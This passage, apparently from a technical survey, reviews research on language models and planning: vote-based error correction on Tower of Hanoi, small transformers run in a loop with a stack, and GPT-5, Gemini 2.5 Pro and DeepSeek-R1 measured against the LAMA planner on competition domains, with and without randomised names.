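If small errors cause the collapse on Tower of Hanoi, correcting them should remove it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported solving the puzzle for 20 disks with all 1,048,575 moves correct. Their system, MAKER, handles each move with separate calls to a language model, which sees only what it needs for that step. The system repeats the step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers in the wrong format, because formatting mistakes often accompany reasoning mistakes.

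If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If the model errs on 1% of its votes, it would fail after about 100 moves on average without voting. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of a perfect run over 20 disks is 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes about four calls per move. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

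Voting can't correct a mistake that the model tends to repeat, but this is less of a problem in Tower of Hanoi because every step follows the same simple rule. The surrounding program also assigns one move to each call in advance, so the run tests execution but not the ability to find a plan. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar step-by-step division as a baseline on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, where the model receives only the current state and returns one move and the next state.

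By the same formula, a model with a 1% error rate would have a 99% chance of completing all 1.1 × 10¹² steps of the 40-proposition task discussed earlier without a mistake, if it used a lead of seven votes and made no systematic mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so errors are a smaller obstacle to long computations than they seem. The model must still work through every step, however, and voting multiplies the number of steps by about seven.

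### Small networks that run a planning algorithm

Chain of Computation, the system in *Planning with Transformers*, solves the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks without voting. Its developers trained a small transformer from scratch and put it in a loop with a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. In each round, the network reads the top instruction. If the instruction is to move five disks from one peg to another, the network replaces it with three: move four disks out of the way, move the fifth disk, and move the four back on top. If the instruction is to move a single disk, the system adds that move to the plan.

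In the Tower of Hanoi, there are only six ways to choose a source and a target peg, so 20 disks need at most about 240 different instructions. The researchers held back 15% of the training pairs, and the trained network solved every puzzle with 1 to 20 disks. This shows that it could fill in instructions it had never seen, but not that it could handle 21 disks, because training covered all the tested sizes.

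An earlier version used numbered memory blocks instead of a stack, and the network had to calculate which block to read next. It solved an average of 92% of the puzzles from 1 to 15 disks when 5% of the training pairs were held back, but only 41% when half were held back. Most errors were arithmetic mistakes with block numbers or disk numbers that the network had not seen. When the researchers handled the arithmetic separately, the failures disappeared.

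On Blocksworld, the same kind of network solved all the test problems with 5 to 40 blocks after training on 500 examples of each size. It solved 92% of the 40-block problems after training on 30 examples of each size, but none after training on five of each size. The network was following the simple fixed strategy for Blocksworld, which is far easier than searching.

The most relevant test for general planning is depth-first search in mazes. A network generated the neighbouring positions, and a stack tracked which to explore next. Together they completed 449 of 450 searches in new mazes of up to 31 × 31 cells, the largest of which required about 242 positions per search. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 780 times as large as the network, completed none, whether it worked in the same loop or wrote out the search in one long text. Letting it reason first did not help.

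So a transformer can learn the steps of a search algorithm, which supports the reply based on chain of thought. However, the mazes were easy in that they had no loops, so the search never had to remember which positions it had already visited. In most planning tasks, different orders of actions lead to the same state, and a search without that record may loop or repeat most of its work.

### Frontier models on competition tasks

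Puzzles with one known algorithm show little about planning across domains. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight domains from the 2023 planning competition's learning track. They generated 45 new tasks per domain so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained general instructions, the domain and task in the standard planning language PDDL, a list of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. The program VAL checked every plan.

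For comparison, LAMA ran only its first search, which stops at the first plan, under the competition's time and memory limits. The whole test was also repeated with every name replaced by a random string. This doesn't affect LAMA or the theoretical complexity of the tasks, but it removes the hints that a word like "truck" gives a language model. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks per domain each system solved, first with the original names and then with random ones.

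| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 | 19 → 3 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 → 33 | 38 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 → 3 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 | 9 → 5 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 → 7 | 9 → 5 | 10 → 0 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 → 38 | 30 → 39 | 38 → 34 |
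| Transport | 33 | 27 → 21 | 22 → 27 | 16 → 9 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 205 → 152 | 155 → 146 | 157 → 93 |

With the original names, GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA. Its lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where LAMA is weak. On the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. Even so, GPT-5 did far better than language models from 2024 and earlier, some of which failed on problems with three blocks.

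Neither theoretical complexity nor plan length predicts which domains are hard for the models. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, while Rovers and Floortile have simple strategies, yet GPT-5's Sokoban total was within one task of its Rovers total and higher than its Floortile total. GPT-5 solved 10 tasks in Floortile, where LAMA's longest plan had 62 actions, and 35 in Miconic, where LAMA's longest had 1,438. The comparison is rough because task sizes aren't matched across domains and LAMA solved only 10 of the 45 Floortile tasks. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 500 actions, so the collapse that Apple measured at 100 to 200 moves was not a fixed limit for language models.

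The results with random names are the clearest evidence that something other than complexity limits these models. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when the names were random and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer, although the renamed tasks were exactly as hard for any algorithm that works from the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer, and it did better on four domains, including Blocksworld, where it matched LAMA. Each model had one attempt per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

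Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the tasks with random names, which suggests that extra computation made up for the missing hints. But DeepSeek-R1 took more than 30 minutes on a handful of these tasks and got all of them wrong. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports token use that grows linearly and an abrupt switch from success to failure, and says that tests on other frontier models would clarify whether both patterns are universal.

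Corrêa and colleagues report that the GPT-5 experiments cost about $100. They stress that LAMA needed only one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 is estimated to need over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Laboratories have since released stronger models, so these 2025 scores do not show the current limit.

These tests also don't measure whether a model can establish that a task has no plan, which is half of the plan-existence question. Corrêa and colleagues and Shojaee and colleagues count a task as solved only if the model produces a valid plan. This matters because River Crossing accidentally included unsolvable tasks. "Impossible" was the right answer for six pairs with a boat for three, but the wrong one when o4-mini gave it for five pairs. The reachability questions that Huang and colleagues used come closer to testing this ability, and neither larger models nor written steps improved results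 on them much.
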